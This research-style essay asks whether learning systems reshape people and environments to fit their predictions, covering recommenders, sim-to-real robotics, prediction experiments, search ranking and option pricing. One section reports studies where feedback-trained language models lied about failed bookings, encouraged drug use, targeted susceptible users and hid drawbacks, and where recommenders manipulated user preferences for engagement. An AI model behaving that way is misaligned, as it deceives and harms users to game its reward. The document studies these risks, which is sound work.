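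Such a recommender can alter opinions without observing them. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who click the same three articles about student politics, Alice because politics interests her and Bob because his friends are in the photographs. The recommender's records of the two students are identical, but Alice is more likely to click an article about federal politics next. What people read can also change their interests. In a simulation, a Q-learning recommender consistently learned to polarise users with its early recommendations, so that later ones matching their new views would succeed more reliably.

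*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) describes a simulation in which a recommender can benefit from users being more predictable. The simulated users choose an item with a probability proportional to e^(β × appeal), where β depends on the user's preferences. If one of two equally common items has 1 more unit of appeal, a user with a β of 1 picks it 73% of the time and a user with a β of 4 picks it 98% of the time. In the simulation, β has local peaks at both of these values, for different preferences. The recommender could therefore get more engagement by moving users towards preferences that made their choices less random.

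A recommender trained for long-term engagement moved users' preferences away from their starting point and concentrated them in one region. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a myopic recommender. But by users' initial preferences, the items they chose scored −0.08 under the long-term recommender and 1.99 under the myopic one.

The reward did not include predictability, so this is the kind of case that the experiments in the last section lacked. The agent made users more predictable because that served another goal, which fits Sotala's argument. But Carroll and colleagues built the link between predictability and engagement into their simulated users, and they say they chose a setting where a recommender would act on its incentive to manipulate. Their result shows that a learner can exploit such a link, but not how often the link exists in real users.

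The myopic recommender also pushed users in the same direction, though less strongly, so hiding the incentive was not enough to prevent this. Carroll and colleagues therefore added reward terms for how well the chosen items suited users' original preferences and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. With these terms, the long-term recommender's engagement fell to 5.28, while the value of its items, judged by users' original preferences, rose to 6.21.

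### Language models that learn from their users

Developers can also train language models on users' reactions, which are cheaper to collect than paid ratings. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) did this with simulated users in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. In each round, they collected conversations with the latest model, labeled those that users had rated especially well or badly, and trained the model on these labels. The starting model had been through safety training and behaved well in nearly all their scenarios, but within a few rounds it learned harmful ways to get good ratings.

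When a booking tool failed, the model told users that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. In therapy-like conversations, it encouraged drug use and violence when users wanted encouragement. Even when only 2% of users would reward such behaviour, the model learned to identify them from their character descriptions and behaved properly with almost everyone else.

One scenario comes closer to reshaping, because the model learned to change what users did in a way that raised its later ratings. Users asked whether to try something harmful, and those who tried it had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The model learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that these users were unrealistic.

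Removing harmful conversations from the training data helped in some scenarios. In the booking scenario, the model stopped lying about bookings but learned to discourage people from booking instead. Adding safety data had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when it made up 75% of the training data.

These conversations lasted only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues found no significant increase in harmful behaviour in exploratory runs of up to ten steps. They attributed this result to unstable training, so the runs are weak evidence of what a better long-term method would do.

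Newer work trains models over whole conversations. *MIMESIS* (2026) trains an agent with a simulated user whose parameters stay fixed, and rewards the agent for completing tasks. The agent's loss excludes the user's words, so the agent isn't directly rewarded for predicting them. It could still gain by steering the user towards replies that make the task easier, because an early response can get credit for how the conversation ends.

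*ΔBelief-RL*, the method in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction* (2026), rewards something closer to predictability. In a game of twenty questions, the model earns reward as the logarithm of its probability for the correct answer rises. A question that raises the probability from one eighth to one quarter raises the logarithm by 0.69. Small models trained this way beat much larger ones. Like a surprise penalty, the reward makes the model less uncertain. But the answer is fixed in advance, so the model can't raise its reward by making the world simpler and has to learn the answer by asking informative questions.

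Most of this evidence depends on simulated users, who may be poor substitutes for people. *PRISM-X* (2026) found that simulated users were more sycophantic than the models they talked to, while real users were less sycophantic than the models. When a simulated user became more sycophantic, the model became less so at its next turn. With real users, each side's sycophancy increased the other's. Long simulated conversations may therefore misrepresent the feedback between user and model that matters here. Simulated users can also make a model look worse than it does with real people. In one comparison from *UserRL* (2025), a model scored 0.56 with a simulated user and 0.78 with real people, who treated the task as a cooperative game and gave it more help.

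### More predictable or more favourable

A model that learns from thumbs-up ratings has an incentive to make people like its answers, whether or not this makes their behaviour easier to predict. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) formally models this situation, in which an AI system can influence the standards people use to judge it. The paper compares eight definitions of alignment and finds that each may either allow undesirable influence or require impractical caution.

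The recommender in Krueger and colleagues' experiment was scored on its accuracy, and its readers did become easier to predict, since almost all of them ended up as one type. In the simulation by Carroll and colleagues, making users more predictable was a way to increase engagement. The experiments with language models measured ratings or success at tasks, and their results do not show whether users' behaviour became more regular.

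When users become more favourable, their ratings sometimes become easier to predict. If a user goes from approving of half of a model's answers to approving of 95%, the average surprise of each rating falls from 0.69 nats to 0.20. But users' reactions can also become harder to predict. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a Meta chatbot partly on "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users attach to about 0.1% of its messages. In a live test, the version with the heaviest weight on these reactions received 28% more of them. Its tone became more bubbly, and strong training also tended to produce sign-offs such as "Bye! Sending Love!" If the rate began at 0.1%, the increase would have made users slightly harder to predict, raising the average surprise of each reaction, or lack of one, from 0.0079 nats to 0.0098.

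## Whether the gap between simulation and reality gives agents a reason to alter reality

Training a robot on real hardware is slow, wears out parts and can be dangerous, so developers often train a policy in a simulator and then copy it to the robot. The *sim-to-real gap* is the difference between the simulator and the world where the robot works. A policy that closely fits its simulator would do better if the world were more like the simulator, which seems to give the robot a reason to change the world.

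### Why policies fail outside the simulator

People write most of a simulator by hand, but its errors do much the same harm as errors in a learned world model. Simulated friction, weights and motor delays differ from the real ones, and rendered images differ from what a camera records. Training can also exploit these differences. Hanna and Stone (2017), in *Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation*, found that walking styles optimised in an unmodified simulator began to overfit its physics almost immediately.

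The loss in performance can be large. James, Wohlhart and colleagues (2018), in *Sim-to-Real via Sim-to-Sim*, trained a camera-guided policy to pick objects out of a tray. The policy succeeded on 99% of attempts in the simulator and 21% on real robot arms.

One way to narrow the gap is to build a better simulator. *RESET* (2026) rebuilds a simulated world from one real demonstration, improves robot programs there and then runs them on real robots, including three types for which it had no demonstration. But some detailed simulators need days to compute a few seconds of movement, according to *Transfer from Simulation to Real World through Learning Deep Inverse Dynamics Model* (Christiano, Shah and colleagues, 2016).

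Developers can instead randomise the simulator, varying its textures, lighting or physics so that the real world is just one more variation. Christiano and colleagues warn that a policy built to work in many possible worlds tends to do worse in the one it actually faces. A third cure is adaptation, in which the robot goes on learning after it leaves the simulator. James and colleagues tested both:

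| Training in the simulator | Success in the simulator | Success on real arms | After 5,000 real grasps |
|---|---|---|---|
| No randomisation | 99% | 21% | 30% |
| Mild randomisation | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Medium randomisation | 98% | 35% | 77% |
| Heavy randomisation | 98% | 33% | 85% |

Randomisation alone helped only a little, but it prepared the policies to learn quickly from real grasps. These methods all change the simulator or the policy rather than the world.

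### Making the real arm follow the simulated one

Christiano and colleagues developed a method that runs the other way. They start from the observation that a simulator often gets the overall movement right even when it gets the details of the motor commands wrong. Their method therefore keeps the movement and replaces the commands. At each step:

1. The policy from the simulator chooses an action.
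2. The simulator calculates what the robot would observe next if it took that action.
3. An *inverse dynamics model*, a neural network trained on the real robot, finds the action that should bring the real robot closest to that observation.

If h is the recent history of observations and actions, π the policy, T the simulator's prediction of the next observation and φ the inverse model, then:

real action = φ( h, T(h, π(h)) )

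Suppose the warehouse robot has an arm. In the simulator, a command of 5 moves the arm 5 cm, but the real arm moves only 80% as far. If the robot used the policy's command of 5 directly, its arm would move 4 cm. With the new method, the simulator's prediction of 5 cm becomes the target, and the inverse model finds the command that reaches it, 5 / 0.8 = 6.25. The real arm then moves 5 cm, as predicted, although the simulator is still wrong about what a command of 5 does.

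To train the inverse model, the robot first follows simulated movements badly, occasionally taking a random action. The model learns to infer each random action from the robot's observations before and after it. The training data are therefore close to the movements the robot will need.

Christiano and colleagues first tested transfer between two simulators, changing the gravity or adding noise to the motors. Without noise, a simulated hopping robot needed about 31,000 samples from the new simulator to reach three quarters of the original policy's performance, and a humanoid needed about 13,000. Learning from scratch takes about 1 million samples for the hopping robot and 70 million for the humanoid. These counts exclude the experience used to train the original policy, but that is easy to collect if it comes from a simulator.

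Noise made the problem harder. With strong motor noise that was fully correlated over time, the humanoid needed 155,000 samples, or 54,000 if the inverse model also received earlier steps, from which it could infer the disturbance. When the strong noise varied more from step to step, Christiano and colleagues list no sample count, presumably because the humanoid never reached the target.

The only test of the method on a real robot used an arm that swung back and forth while a bungee cord pulled on its middle. Over ten trials, the arm's movement differed from the simulated movement by 3.72% on average. With a standard controller that pushed the arm towards the same simulated positions, the difference was 4.49%. The test measured only how closely the real arm matched the simulation, so it shows that a robot can make a simulator's predictions come true, but not that this helps the robot get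 more done.

This is ordinary control, because the robot changed its commands while the arm and cord responded to any given command as before. If the policy's environment includes the inverse model, then that environment did change, since a command of 5 from the policy used to move the arm 4 cm and now moves it 5 cm. But the researchers added the inverse model, and it altered only the robot's own software.

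The method also works only if the motors can produce the predicted state. If the arm accepts no command above 6, it can move only 4.8 cm. And if a crate that isn't in the simulator blocks the real aisle, no motor command will put the robot where the simulator predicts it will be a second later. The robot would first have to move the crate, which might take many steps, and the method doesn't look for such plans.

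### Following a reference model

Control engineers use a related technique called *model reference control*. The designer specifies a reference model of how a machine should respond to commands, and a controller drives the machine so that its output follows the model's. In the adaptive version, the controller uses the difference between the two outputs to adjust itself.

For the warehouse robot's arm, the reference model could be an arm that moves exactly as far as commanded. The controller multiplies each command by a gain, k, which starts at 1. After each move, it increases k by a tenth of the shortfall in centimetres. With a command of 5, the adjustments go like this:

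| Move | Gain k | Distance moved | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 4.00 cm | 1.00 cm |
| 2 | 1.10 | 4.40 cm | 0.60 cm |
| 3 | 1.16 | 4.64 cm | 0.36 cm |
| 10 | 1.25 | 4.99 cm | 0.01 cm |

The gain approaches 1.25, which turns a command of 5 into 6.25. The controller then applies the same correction as the inverse model without predicting what the arm will do.

The reference model is a specification, though it resembles a world model that the controller makes true. Like the model M in Wentworth's equivalence, it describes what someone wants. If the designer had specified a sluggish arm, the controller would have made the arm sluggish. The simulator in Christiano and colleagues' method is both a world model and a specification, because its developers wrote it to describe a robot and the method uses its output as a target. Using its output this way works only where the simulated movement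 is worth copying.

### Making the simulator follow the real arm

Hanna and Stone used similar parts to do the opposite, making the simulated robot move like the real one. They trained one network to predict how the real robot responds to a command and another to find the simulator command that produces a given movement. If the policy commands 5 in training, the first network predicts that the real arm would move 4 cm. The second finds that a command of 4 would move the simulated arm that far, so the simulator carries out that command instead. The policy therefore practises with an arm as weak as the real one and can learn by itself to command 6.25 when the arm needs to move 5 cm.

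Because both networks are imperfect, Hanna and Stone blended the corrected command with the original to keep the robot steady. They tested the method on a NAO, a small humanoid robot, starting from one of the fastest walks available for it. Two rounds of correction and training raised its speed from 19.52 to 27.97 cm per second, an increase of 43%. However, the starting speed was measured when they requested 75% of the walk's full speed. When they requested full speed, the original walk reached 24.3 cm per second, which reduces the increase to 15%. Each round took tens of thousands of simulated walks, but the first took only 65 real ones.

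They also compared their correction with adding random noise to the robot's actions, using a more realistic simulator in place of the real world. Over ten trials, training with neither improved the walk by 11% on average and failed to find a stable improvement seven times. Training with noise improved it by 19% and failed five times, while training with the correction improved it by 22% and failed once.

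The correction is accurate only for movements like those it learned from. It gets worse as the walk changes, so Hanna and Stone had to collect new data before the second round. It can also fail when the robot pushes against something, because there may be no simulator command that reproduces the real movement. *Stochastic Grounded Action Transformation for Robot Learning in Simulation* (2020) contrasts this approach with randomisation, which aims for a policy that works in any environment, whereas a corrected simulator prepares the policy for one in particular. A robot trained in an accurate copy of its workplace has no need to make the workplace more like the simulator.

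### Making camera images look simulated

James and colleagues made what the policy sees of the real world look more like the simulator. They trained a network to turn simulated images with random textures and lighting into images of the same scenes with plain colours and a fixed light. When the network receives a real camera image, it produces a plain image like those the grasping policy trained on.

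This raised real-world grasping success from 21% to 70% without any real images in training. After 5,000 real grasps, success reached 91%. The system trained on 580,000 real grasps scored 87%, and 96% after another 28,000.

A good translation still shows where the objects are, unlike the photograph taped over the warehouse robot's lens. Poor translations hurt performance. They sometimes left marks in the image that the policy could not distinguish from a small object, so the robot often failed to notice that its gripper was empty and seldom tried again. The policy also received the original image, and it started to retry after training on real grasps. James and colleagues think the policy had begun to use more information from the original image.

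### Moving the robot to familiar conditions

Several newer methods try to return a policy to conditions it already handles well, and most move only the robot. *Mobi-π* (2025) deals with arm policies that were trained from a few camera positions and fail when a mobile robot parks somewhere else. It builds a 3D reconstruction of the room, renders the view from possible parking places and chooses one where the view resembles the training data. *N2M* (Chai, Lee and Lim, 2025) instead learns from the policy's own attempts which parking places suit it.

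*Latent Policy Barrier* (2025) applies the idea while the robot is moving. A learned dynamics model predicts where the policy's actions will lead, and the method adjusts them to bring the robot back towards states that human experts demonstrated. The model learns partly from the policy's poor early attempts in training, because expert demonstrations contain few mistakes. Some robot policies now predict the camera images that should follow their actions. A planner can use these images as targets, much as Christiano and colleagues used the simulator's next observation.

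Choosing a parking place is avoidance, and steering back towards demonstrated states is avoidance or ordinary control.

### Surroundings that people build for machines

People do reshape the world to suit machines. A warehouse operator can put coded markers on the floor so that robots always know where they are, and keep people out of the robots' area. A city can close a lane to cyclists and pedestrians so that driverless shuttles meet fewer surprises. (A shuttle company that simply runs its vehicles on quiet roads is practising avoidance.)

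The philosopher Luciano Floridi calls this *enveloping*. In industrial robotics, a robot's envelope is the space within which it can work, and Floridi extends the term to any environment that people have fitted to a machine's limited abilities. One of his examples is the dishwasher. Engineers built a box in which hot water and a rack are enough to clean plates, instead of a robot that washes them at a sink as a person would. Floridi worries that people may also end up adapting their own lives to suit the machines.

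Enveloping is strong evidence that reshaping the environment can cost less than building a more capable machine. But designers and operators made that choice, so it isn't evidence that machines have a reason to reshape their environment. They pay for both the floor markings and the software, so they can compare the costs, and one set of markings can serve a whole fleet. A robot rewarded for its own deliveries would gain only from the markings' effect on those deliveries.

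People also restore surroundings so that robots can learn. In *Principal Steering Subspaces for Online Adaptation of Frozen Generative Robot Policies* (2026), a human operator resets the scene after each attempt while the software updates the policy. *ENPIRE* (2026) has an AI agent reset the scene using a series of tools. For delicate tasks, the agent resets to the start of the hardest part, such as the moment before the robot inserts a pin. This gives the robot practice where it most needs it, which is almost the opposite of arranging the world to suit a policy that has stopped learning.

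### Robots that rearrange the scene

Some robots arrange the world to suit an existing policy. *Out-of-Distribution Recovery with Object-Centric Keypoint Inverse Policy for Visuomotor Imitation Learning* (2024) describes a robot that learned to pick up a bottle from one part of a table. If the bottle starts elsewhere, a recovery policy guides the system back towards the conditions in the training data, and then the original policy takes over. The method calculates the direction of recovery from the positions of objects in the training data.

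*Prepare Before You Act* (Dai, Keyser and Losey, 2025) tested the idea on four real tasks, using a robot arm that learned each task from 20 demonstrations. Before starting, the arm checks the scene. If the scene looks too difficult, the arm moves, pushes or turns objects until the scene looks easy enough. For example, it pulls a bowl closer to a carrot before putting the carrot in, or removes a box that hides a block.

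Dai and colleagues give a mathematical reason to expect this to help. The generalisation gap is the difference between a policy's average error on new cases and its error on the training examples. Under their assumptions, its upper limit is proportional to

√( total variance of the starting states / number of training examples )

Suppose a cup's position varies with a standard deviation of 10 cm in each of two directions, for a total variance of 200 cm². If the robot first moves the cup so that the standard deviation in each direction falls to 5 cm, the total variance falls to 50 cm² and the limit halves. Halving the limit with data alone would take four times as many examples. The derivation assumes linear models, which these robots don't use, so it is more useful for explaining the idea than for predicting the results.

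Less variety isn't always better. Dai and colleagues point out that if the robot always put the cup in the same place behind the box, the cup's position would vary less, but the camera still couldn't see it.

Each task had 15 test scenes, about 80% of which differed from the training conditions. The rearranging robot succeeded more often than the alternatives on every task, including the same kind of policy without rearrangement. Without rearrangement, the policy needed at least 70 demonstrations per task to do about as well, and an expert took an hour or more to provide them. Rearrangement needed about 10 minutes of video of people tidying the scene and 20 minutes of a person steering the robot through play with objects. The 20 basic demonstrations would add about 17 minutes at the expert's rate, so rearrangement saved a modest amount of human time. This comparison leaves out the time the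 robot spends rearranging on every run.

This is the best evidence here against the sceptic's advice to correct the model first, since learning to tidy took less human time than learning to cope with untidiness. But Dai and colleagues built the tendency to tidy into the system. The network that scores the scene never compares it with the policy's training data. It was trained on the videos, with later frames labelled as easier because the researchers assumed that people simplify a scene as they go. The robot is therefore copying people who tidy up, which requires no information about its own policy's weaknesses.

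### Whether an agent would restore its training conditions

The remaining argument is that an agent trained in simulation might do all this without being told to. Suppose the warehouse robot trained in a simulation where the aisles were always clear, and it delivers 99% of parcels when an aisle is clear but only 50% when the aisle contains a crate. If each delivery adds 1 to the robot's reward and moving a crate subtracts 0.2, then moving a crate is worthwhile because it raises expected deliveries by 0.49.

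Randomised training weakens this motive. If the simulator had put crates in random places, the robot might deliver 97% of parcels with the aisle clear and 92% with a crate in it. Moving the crate would then take the same effort but raise the delivery rate by only 5 percentage points, so the robot should leave it where it is.

The motive weakens more when training closes more of the gap between simulation and reality. In James and colleagues' grasping tests, randomisation left simulated and real success rates more than 60 percentage points apart, so a robot that could make its tray resemble the simulator might still have gained a lot. After adaptation with 5,000 real grasps, the difference was between 13 and 21 points, which left far less motive to alter the tray.

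Even if the robot would gain from altering its surroundings, it needs some sign that conditions have changed. Suppose the delivery shelf always stood by the window in the simulator, and the robot learned to take parcels to the window. If staff move the shelf, the robot may keep delivering parcels competently to the window, which is now the wrong place. Moving the shelf back would make its policy correct again, but the robot has no sign that anything is wrong.

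The agent also has to work out which changes affect its task. *Imagining Recovery* (2026) tests robots after someone has rearranged the objects around them, and observes that restoring everything is never the low-effort solution. Finally, the agent has to predict what its own rearranging will do. If it never rearranged anything in training, a penalty for uncertainty would discourage it from trying.

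Training alone is unlikely to supply this knowledge. In a simulator where the aisles are always clear, a robot never earns a reward for clearing one. A simulator with movable crates can reward the robot for clearing them, but crates are then part of its training conditions and clearing them is part of its task. To restore conditions that it never lost in training, an agent would have to reason about how it was trained and where its policy is weak. A capable planner might do that, but the policies in these experiments only map observations to actions. Where a robot did return to familiar conditions, its designers had given it the means to do so.

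The grasping system trained on 580,000 real grasps comes closest to an unprompted case. James and colleagues attribute much of its eventual 96% success rate to behaviours such as probing, trying again and pushing objects into new positions. Pushing an object to make it easier to grip changes the world to suit the policy. But the system didn't learn in simulation, so it had no simulated conditions to restore, and ordinary planning for a successful grasp is enough to explain its behaviour.

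## Whether predictions change the people and markets they describe

People, unlike robot arms, often respond to forecasts. A system can therefore make people fit its predictions, but only if they respond to them. The strength of their response also limits how much the system can gain. Most of the experiments with recommenders and chatbots used simulated users, so the experimenters chose how strongly those users would respond. Studies of real people and markets can show how strong the response is.

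### Choosing as if an AI already knows

In *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider*, Naito and Shirado (2026) tested how people choose when they think an AI has predicted their choice. They adapted Newcomb's paradox, a puzzle from decision theory. Box A always holds $1. Box B holds $3 if the AI predicted that the participant would take only Box B, and nothing if it predicted that they would take both. Participants know that the contents are already fixed, but not what the AI predicted.

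| | AI predicted Box B only | AI predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Takes Box B only | $3 | $0 |
| Takes both boxes | $4 | $1 |

Whatever the AI predicted, taking both boxes pays $1 more than taking Box B alone. But people who think the AI can predict them may treat their own choice as evidence of what it predicted. They would then expect $3 from taking Box B alone and $1 from taking both.

In the first study, with 200 people, 41% took only Box B when they thought an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when they thought a random wheel had decided the contents. In the second, with 601 people, the figures were 45% for an AI, 42% for an AI participants had chatted with first, and 15.3% for a random generator. People who faced an AI in these studies earned 10.7% to 42.9% less than they would have by always taking both boxes, depending on what the AI predicted.

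The third study asked 303 people to make choices in imaginary situations, such as whether to turn down a job interview because another employer might have predicted they would attend it. Participants gave up the sure benefit, such as the interview, in 26.7% of cases with an AI predictor, 36.6% with a human expert and 10.6% with no predictor. So people respond to predictions from human experts too, and perhaps more strongly.

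Trust in the AI's accuracy doesn't fully explain these choices. If p is the chance that the AI is right, treating the choice as evidence of the AI's prediction favours taking Box B alone only when 3p > 1 + 3(1 − p), or p > 2/3. In the second study, participants estimated the AI's accuracy at 62% to 63% on average, and those who took one box gave similar estimates to those who took both. Some people who took only Box B wrote that they expected the AI to predict a cautious choice and wanted to do the opposite. If the AI did predict that, Box B was empty and they got nothing. Confusion may therefore explain part of the effect, even though everyone had to pass a comprehension check.

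### A fixed prediction that became more accurate

In the fourth study, 201 people made the choice five times and saw the AI's prediction and their payoff after each round. For about half of them the AI predicted Box B only, and for the rest it predicted both boxes. These predictions stayed the same in every round, but their overall accuracy rose from 50.7% in the first round to 59.2% in the last.

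The increase in people taking both boxes came from the group that the AI always predicted would do so. Box B was always empty for them, so anyone who took it alone earned nothing, and by the last round only 30.6% still took it alone. In the other group, the proportion taking only Box B hardly changed.

The AI was a fixed rule with no score to improve and no way to respond to people's choices, so it had no incentive to influence them. People adapted to the payoffs that its predictions produced, which made the predictions more accurate. Self-fulfilling predictions are therefore not enough to show that a predictor was trying to fulfil them. Naito and Shirado add that observers might mistake this improvement for the AI becoming more skilled.

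This study had no control group, and finding Box B empty may have influenced people more than any faith in the AI. They could have learned that Box B never paid, as they would have if a random device had left it empty five times. Their estimates of the AI's accuracy stayed at about 58% throughout. The prediction came true partly because the system acted on it, as in the earlier example of the bank and the loan applicant.

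The other group may be better evidence of a lasting belief. They would have earned $4 by taking both boxes, but about half still took only Box B in the last round. Someone who took only Box B every time saw five correct predictions and never found out that the AI would have made the same prediction whatever they chose. Their belief could survive like the false beliefs that Fudenberg and Levine described, because they never tested it.

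### Measuring the power to steer

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, proposed a measure of how much a firm can change people's behaviour through its algorithms. Let z(u) be the data that describe person u now, such as which videos they watch, and let z_f(u) be what those data would be if the firm took action f. The firm's *performative power* is

P = max over f of the average over u of E[ dist( z(u), z_f(u) ) ]

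Here dist measures how far apart two sets of data are, and E is the average over random outcomes. Suppose the warehouse has 20 workers, and the distance is 1 for a worker who changes where they leave a crate and 0 for one who doesn't. If the most influential announcement on the staff-room screen would make five of them change where they leave a crate, the forecaster's power is 5/20, or 0.25.

Hardt and colleagues use this idea to distinguish two ways a firm can improve its predictions. It can *learn* about people as they are, or *steer* them towards behaviour that is easier to predict. For example, a video platform could reward creators for making consistent videos, so that their audiences become more predictable.

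Write R(φ, θ) for the average loss of model θ on data from a time when the firm was using model φ. When the firm switches to θ, its loss is

R(θ, θ) = R(φ, θ) + [ R(θ, θ) − R(φ, θ) ]

The firm can reduce the first term by learning from data it already has. The bracket is the effect of steering, the change in loss caused by people's response to the new model. In the earlier example of a forecast that changes the odds, a forecaster that has been announcing 2/3 has a loss of 0.222. Announcing 1 would give a loss of 0.333 on its past data, so a forecaster that only learns will stay at 2/3. But announcing 1 also makes the event more likely, which reduces the loss by 0.233, to 0.100.

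A theorem shows that steering can improve on learning by at most 4LP, where L is the most the loss can change when the data change by one unit and P measures how much people respond to the forecaster. In the example, L is 1 and P is about 0.47, so the limit is about 1.87, far above the actual gain of 0.122. The theorem is more informative when people hardly respond. If P were 0.01, steering could gain at most 0.04, and the forecaster would lose little by treating people's behaviour as given.

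Competition can also reduce a firm's power to steer its users. In one model, two firms that offer perfect substitutes have no such power. In another, users spread themselves evenly among many firms, and each firm gains less from steering as the number of firms grows. If the firms collude, they regain the power of a monopoly. The incentive to steer people therefore depends on a predictor's position in the market as well as on how its designers score it.

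### Moving a search result down the page

Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, measured this power in online search. They wrote a browser extension that randomly rearranged the page each time a participant searched on Google or Bing. It could swap two of the top three results or hide advertisements and shopping boxes, but never added anything. The changes took about 40 milliseconds, too short a time for people to notice. From September 2023 to January 2024, 85 people used the extension for their everyday searches, and the cleaned data contained 45,625 clicks.

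On Google, the top result normally received 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, its share fell to 24%. When swapped with the third, it lost 27 percentage points, more than half of its clicks.

Whichever result the extension put first received the most clicks on average. If a search engine treated its ranking as a prediction of what people would click, the clicks would seem to confirm each of these rankings. But Google's original top result got more clicks in first place than the other results did when they were put there, so people were also responding to relevance.

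The effect was larger when the researchers combined changes. On searches where Google showed a shopping box, the first result lost 66% of its clicks when it moved down one place and the page also showed advertisements and boxes. These searches made up only 3.2% of the data, but they are relevant to the antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion for favouring its own shopping service.

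Mendler-Dünner and colleagues calculated how much traffic Google could redirect from a rival shopping site. Suppose 80% of the site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive while the site is among the top two results. If rearranging the results page takes away 53% of these clicks on average, Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.53).

The participants were people the researchers had contacted personally, so other users might respond differently, and only about 600 of the searches were on Bing. The experiment showed that page order changes what people click, but did not show that it changes their interests, and its design assumed that one rearranged page would not affect later searches. There are also limits to how much a search engine can influence people. The European Commission's case included an experiment on Bing that had to stop after a week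 because the changes made the results noticeably worse.

### Option prices and the formula for them

The search study's title comes from *An Engine, Not a Camera*, in which MacKenzie (2006) argued that economists' models of financial markets helped to change those markets. One of his main cases is the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options, which appeared in 1973, the year the Chicago Board Options Exchange opened. A call option gives its holder the right to buy a share at a set price by a set date.

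The formula comes from copying an option with simpler assets. Suppose a share costs $100 and will be worth either $120 or $90 when the option expires, and borrowing is free. An option to buy the share at $100 will then pay either $20 or nothing. Someone who borrows $60 and buys two thirds of a share will get the same, since that holding will be worth $80 or $60 and they owe $60. This takes $6.67 of their own money, so the option should also cost $6.67. If it cost $8, a trader could sell it, buy the copy and keep $1.33 without risk, which is called *arbitrage*.

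Black and Scholes extended the idea to continuously moving share prices by continuously adjusting the copy. Their model assumes that traders pay no fees, can borrow freely and can easily sell borrowed shares, but real markets didn't meet these conditions. MacKenzie and Millo (2003), in *Constructing a market, performing theory*, concluded that the formula succeeded because markets changed in ways that made its assumptions more accurate and because traders used it in arbitrage, not because it described a pattern that already existed.

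According to *Performativity in Science. The Rise and Fall of the Black-Scholes Model*, a University of Turku blog post, traders on the exchange carried printed option values because entering numbers into programmed calculators took too long. If the printed value of an option was $6.67 and others were paying $8, a trader had a reason to sell, and selling pushed the price down towards the printed value.

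Nicolas Brisset dates the empirical success that MacKenzie and Millo describe to the years from 1973 to 1987. Any measure of how closely prices matched the formula depends on the tester's choices. The formula needs the share's *volatility*, or how much its price fluctuates, which nobody can observe directly. Market prices also vary between trades. MacKenzie describes an example from the economist Mark Rubinstein in which Polaroid's share price stayed at $37.50 while the same option traded once at $3.25, eight times at $3.375 and once at $3.50. Rubinstein used weighted averages and left out the first and last 1,000 seconds of each trading day.

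The formula's success ended with the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of American shares fell by 22.6%. If the formula were right, options on the same share that expire on the same date would all imply the same volatility. Since the crash, options that protect against a large fall have tended to cost more than a single volatility would imply, a pattern known as the *volatility skew*. MacKenzie thinks that using the original model no longer makes it more accurate, although traders still use adapted versions.

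A rival explanation is that the formula was correct. Traders who used wrong prices lost money to those who used right ones, so prices would have approached the formula even if no economist had published it. MacKenzie accepts part of this. Widespread use can't make just any formula true. He asks what would have happened if an algebraic mistake had doubled the formula's values. In the example above, a trader could have sold the option for $13.33, copied it for $6.67 and kept the difference, so the wrong formula would not have lasted.

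But if the formula had only described how options trade, it should have fitted well before traders adopted it and continued to fit after 1987. Its defenders can reply that it is correct only when its assumptions hold, and that trading conditions may have improved for unrelated reasons. MacKenzie acknowledges that a better fit is consistent with the formula's influence but doesn't prove it. The two explanations are compatible, because arbitrage would probably have moved prices toward the formula's values anyway, and the formula helped traders find the price gaps.

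In either case, the traders didn't need to care whether the formula was accurate. They made money from gaps between the formula's values and market prices, and their trading closed those gaps, so they would have earned more if the gaps had stayed open. An AI system that traded for profit could likewise bring a market closer to its model with no reason to want the model to be true.

### What a learning predictor could do with this

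People respond strongly enough to give some predictors an opportunity to make the world fit their predictions, especially predictors that control what people see or earn. But none of these studies included an artificial agent that could choose its predictions for their effects. Naito and Shirado's AI followed a fixed rule, the browser extension rearranged results at random, and the option traders were people.

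The box experiment suggests how training might lead a system to influence people in ways that make its predictions more accurate. In the first round, the two fixed rules were about equally accurate, so a learner scored only on that round would have had no reason to prefer either. By the fifth, always predicting both boxes was right about 69% of the time, compared with about 49% for always predicting Box B only. A developer who kept the more accurate rule after five rounds would choose the one that left Box B empty. Participants earned about $0.69 on average in the last round under that rule and $3.51 under the other.

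A trained system would find such a rule only if it tried different predictions on people and was scored over enough rounds for them to adapt. Recommenders trained for long-term engagement have exploited similar opportunities with simulated users. To test whether a predictor would do the same with real people, researchers could let it choose its predictions, score it on accuracy over several rounds, and compare it with a predictor whose score people's reactions can't affect.
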